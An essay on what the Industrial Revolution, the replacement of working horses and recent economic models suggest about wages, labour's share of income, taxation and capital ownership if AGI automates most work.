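Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. If extrapolated, the equation makes output infinite, with a median date of 2047. In 1960, three scientists used a similar equation to predict that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1 per cent a year.

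Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could accelerate again or collapse. This is reasonable, but it is little help in predicting when either would happen. The data are also weak, because Hanson's output figures for most of history are converted from population estimates, many of them from the McEvedy and Jones atlas that Guinnane criticises.

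### Why did wages lag behind output?

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

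Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. New technology made each worker more effective, but effective workers needed more machines, buildings and housing. Until people had built these, capital was the scarcer input and its owners received most of the gain. The two-input example from the beginning, with σ = 0.5, shows the same sequence.

| | Output | Wage | Return on a machine | Labour share |
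|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 machines, 100 workers | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Each worker becomes twice as effective | 133 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 33% |
| The number of machines doubles too | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the second row, output rises by a third while the wage falls by 11 per cent. The high return on machines then pays for more of them, and in the third row workers receive their full share of the gain. Allen estimates that σ was about 0.2 in 1810, which makes the lag in wages worse. σ was this low because many trades had only one practical way of working, and every new job in a growing city required another dwelling.

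Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, landlords saved about 14 per cent of their rents, and workers on average saved nothing. As profits grew, investment rose from 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s, and by mid-century capital had caught up. When Allen removes population growth from the simulation, the pause disappears, because the economy no longer has to equip so many new workers. This matters for comparisons with today, when the workforce in rich countries is growing slowly.

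Allen set the model to match only the income shares in 1770 and 1860, and it also reproduced the timing of the changes in between. That supports his explanation if the wage figures are right, but other historians have produced very different ones.

| Increase from 1780 to 1840 | |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wage, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
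| Real wage, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |
| Feinstein's pay data divided by the price of British output | 44% |

Crafts points out that Allen's own method gives 39 per cent for output per worker, not 46. The last row of the table matters more. Labour's share of income depends on how wages compare with the price of what workers make, while what workers can afford depends on how wages compare with the price of what they buy. Cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper, so British workers' pay rose much faster relative to the price of their products than relative to the price of the goods they bought.

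With this correction, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen had found a fall to 44 per cent. Allen had anticipated the objection and calculated shares at current prices, which gave a smaller fall, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But in later work on the incomes of different social classes, Allen put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Workers' living standards probably lagged behind output for several decades, but it is much less likely that their share of income fell.

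Slow wage growth was also better than it looks. Crafts estimates that wages would have fallen by about a quarter between 1770 and 1820 if rapid population growth had still depressed them as it once did. Instead they rose by 12 per cent.

Some workers suffered very large losses that averages don't show. Machines took over spinning before weaving, so cheap yarn made hand weavers scarce. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then took over weaving, and by 1830 pay was back to 75 pence. The number of hand weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. This is the closest historical match for Restrepo's example, where wages jump when computers can do one of two tasks and fall when they can do both. Many weavers entered the trade during the boom, when pay was a misleading guide to the trade's future.

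### What happened to the landowners?

Land's share of British income fell from 21.8 per cent in 1770 to 8.5 per cent in 1860. But output grew about 4.6-fold over the same period, so landowners' total real income rose by about 80 per cent.

On Crafts's figures, rent per acre rose by about 77 per cent between 1770 and 1860 and pay per worker by 67 per cent, both measured against the price of British output. Land's share of income still fell sharply while labour's stayed steady, because the number of workers nearly tripled and the amount of farmland rose by only about a quarter. An input's share can therefore shrink simply because the economy adds more of everything else.

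This is the closest parallel to what happens to labour in models of AGI. In Restrepo's two-task economy, the wage stays at 1 while labour's share of income falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, because compute grows while the number of workers stays fixed.

Industry made British farmland more valuable as long as Britain had to feed a growing population mostly from its own fields. Rents levelled off after 1873 and then fell sharply in absolute terms, when railways and steamships brought in cheap grain from vast areas of American farmland. Workers could likewise gain while machines do work different from theirs, then lose once machines can do their work for less.

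Landowners also had political power. Until 1846, the Corn Laws kept food prices high by restricting grain imports. Workers might likewise use the law to keep machines out of some jobs, but the Corn Laws protected landowners at the expense of everyone who bought bread.

### Are people in the same position as horses?

Working horses are a better example of an input that machines replaced almost completely. Their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, more than 130 years after Watt's patent, and fell below two million by 1924, according to a passage quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Trains had taken over long journeys and steam engines drove factory machinery, but horses still pulled ploughs and made short deliveries until the internal combustion engine could do that work too. Horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough "wage", but it would not have paid for their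 feed.

Wassily Leontief expected human labour to lose its central role in production, just as horses had lost theirs on farms (Leontief (1983), *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*). An earlier article, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief (1979)), uses horses to show how output per worker could mislead. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises as the number of horses falls, even though each horse is becoming less useful. In the two-task economy, output per worker rises from 10 to 100 between the last two rows of the table, but the wage does not change.

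Leontief's forecast was wrong for at least the next few decades. He expected unemployment to keep rising, but Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the American rate, above 10 per cent in late 1982, was repeatedly 5.5 per cent or lower in later decades. New industries and products created work that Leontief had mostly ignored. This is good evidence that job losses from partial automation do not accumulate for ever, but weak evidence about machines that could also do the new work.

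He also saw that people, unlike horses, "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote", so a government that let their incomes collapse would face consequences. Voting protects people only while governments can tax the owners of machines and still need the public's consent. Even then, people in a country with few machines cannot vote for a share of another country's output.

A second difference between horses and people is ownership. A horse's owner kept everything it earned above its feed, whereas people own their labour and can own machines too. Conversable Economist quotes Leontief's example of a prosperous farming family in Iowa. After half a century of mechanisation, the family worked far fewer hours and might have earned less in wages, but lived much better on the income from its machines. These gains went to people who owned machines and stayed in farming. The same article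 points out that farming's share of American workers fell from between 25 and 30 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent over that period, so about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had to find other work.

Unlike horses, people are also customers, and they may go on paying for human teachers, musicians or carers. This helps workers only if customers have money to spend on them. If a few owners receive nearly all income, demand for human work depends on those owners' tastes. People without machines could trade with one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AGI, but they would still have to pay for land.

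### Machines that need no operators

The Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to wages in these models because its machines needed workers. Somebody had to tend a spinning machine, and a railway needed drivers, signalmen and porters. Every extra machine made workers more valuable, which is why Engels' pause ended.

In Allen's account, owners reinvested their profits, which eventually raised wages. When machines can also do labour's tasks, as in the right-hand half of the first table in the opening section, adding more machines does not change the wage. Workers in that model do not share the gain, even if owners save and invest as much as British capitalists did.

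Allen's mechanism would still work during a partial transition, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model when wages recover from a bout of automation. The British record is therefore a reason to expect a recovery only if people keep part of the work that limits output. If they keep none of it, better technology could still raise wages, as in the version of Restrepo's model that includes research, but not because machines need workers.

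When Leontief was writing, some factories already ran with almost no operators. He describes a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and employed fewer than 50 people per shift. The people who built, supplied and repaired such plants still earned wages, but AGI as these models define it would do that work too.

### Taxes when wages are a small part of income

Most governments depend heavily on taxing work. A 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 60 per cent, but only 3 per cent when the share is 10 per cent. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and his University of Virginia colleague Lee Lockwood study how governments could replace this revenue.

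They recommend relying more on consumption taxes as labour's share of income falls. Somebody who lives on profits pays no wage tax but does pay a consumption tax when spending the money. A consumption tax also doesn't apply to reinvested profits, so it need not discourage people from building machines.

That advantage eventually becomes a weakness, because if AI systems produce most output and use most of it to build more AI, human consumption becomes a small part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose taxing the AI systems themselves at a second stage. They compare this to harvesting a growing resource, since whatever the government takes now can no longer grow. If the stock of machines grows by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, taking 1 per cent of the stock each year leaves it 16 per cent smaller after 20 years than it would have been without the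 tax. The best rate depends on how much people value income now compared with income later.

The disagreement between Restrepo and Korinek affects how much such a tax would reduce output. In Restrepo's model, compute grows at a rate set outside the model, so taxing its owners would not reduce output, much as a tax on the rent of bare land would not. If builders supply compute in response to profits, as Korinek assumes, a heavy tax would lead them to build fewer machines.

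### Should governments steer technology instead?

A government could also try to change which machines people invent, an idea Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz study in *Steering Technological Progress*. If governments could move money between people at no cost, their best policy would be to let technology develop freely and share out the gains. Real taxes and benefits have costs, so it makes sense to combine them with some steering towards inventions that raise the lowest incomes. Korinek tentatively mentions robot taxes as an example.

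Steering technology to raise wages becomes less useful as labour's share of GDP shrinks. If it raises all wages by 10 per cent, workers gain 6 per cent of GDP when their share is 60 per cent, but only 0.5 per cent when it is 5 per cent. If the policy lowers output by 1 per cent in both cases, the government could help workers more in the second by leaving technology alone and giving them the 1 per cent that would have been lost.

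Leontief opposed steering technology towards methods that use more labour, because he thought this would slow progress and do more harm than unemployment. He preferred shorter working hours combined with income support. Workers had once taken much of the gain from machines as shorter hours. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then hardly changed over the next 30 years. Sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours would not maintain incomes once that work earns little.

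### Who will own the machines?

If nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income depends on who owns the capital. Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that inequality would then grow without a natural limit. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow under capitalism in general, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, when more capital made workers relatively scarce and raised wages, but would be right once machines replaced workers.

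Suppose two families earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth, and one reinvests four-fifths of this income while the other reinvests one-fifth. The first fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and the second by 2 per cent. After 30 years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second is 5.6 times what it was at the start. A family with neither wealth nor a wage has nothing to invest.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital or its income could prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners could otherwise move their machines to low-tax countries. Getting nearly every government to agree may be the largest obstacle. The forecast of extreme inequality depends on large fortunes staying together, but heirs have usually divided, spent or given away much of what they inherited.

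Capital taxes also reduce investment. In Allen's Britain this would have hurt workers, because profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages. With AGI, slower investment would do less harm to wages but would leave less output to share. A consumption tax discourages investment less, but it lets owners build up as much wealth as they like, along with whatever political power comes with it. Another option is to spread ownership itself through "universal basic capital", which Korinek lists. This would give everyone some machines, as the Iowa family had, instead of a payment that depends on each year's budget.

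### How much redistribution would workers need?

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the George Mason University economist Tabarrok (2026) thinks the answer may be very little. A smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth as much as a larger share of the old one, as it was for British landowners. Tabarrok extended the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues from 2030 to a ten-year horizon. Workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI only in the modest scenario.

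This result depends on how fast people build capital. In the version of the extreme scenario where the supply of capital responds least to its rental price, total labour income in 2030 is 17 per cent lower than without AI. Making up the difference would take about 8 per cent of GDP. Tabarrok's longer horizon helps his case because it gives people more time to build capital.

Cognitive workers lose out in the extreme scenario even when the total is unchanged. Tabarrok expects much of the adjustment to happen without payments, as accountants retire and young people train as nurses instead. If careers last 40 years, about a quarter of accountants retire in a decade, but only a tenth in four years. This adjustment therefore works well for slow changes but badly for the extreme scenario, and it works only while nursing remains a human job.

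Tabarrok would make up some of the remaining loss by moving taxes from wages to consumption. At a labour share of 45 per cent, each dollar of tax moved saves workers 55 cents, because owners of capital pay 55 per cent of the new tax. Moving taxes worth 5 per cent of GDP would therefore save workers 2.75 per cent of GDP. This assumes that workers' share of consumption equals their share of income. Their share of consumption is probably higher at first, because they save less than owners. If it were 60 per cent, each dollar moved would save them 40 cents.

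This shift can also achieve only so much, because a government cannot cut taxes on wages below zero without paying a subsidy. With a labour share of 10 per cent and a 30 per cent wage tax, moving the whole tax to consumption would raise workers' take-home income from 7 to 9.7 per cent of GDP. Workers would gain a lot, but the change would not replace wages that had disappeared.

Korinek and colleagues think that fully compensating cognitive workers, at about 9 per cent of GDP, would have no precedent. Tabarrok replies that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slave owners roughly 5 per cent of GDP when it abolished slavery. Both payments were smaller than 9 per cent and neither was permanent. The second is also an odd precedent for helping workers, since the money went to the owners and none went to the people they had enslaved. It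 shows that a government can pay a great deal to a group with political influence.

Tabarrok's standard is that workers as a group should earn no less than they would have without AI. Restrepo's two-task economy easily meets that standard, even though workers end up with only a tiny share of income. Whether that is enough depends on how much people care about their share of income as well as their purchasing power, and on whether land and housing prices rise faster than wages.
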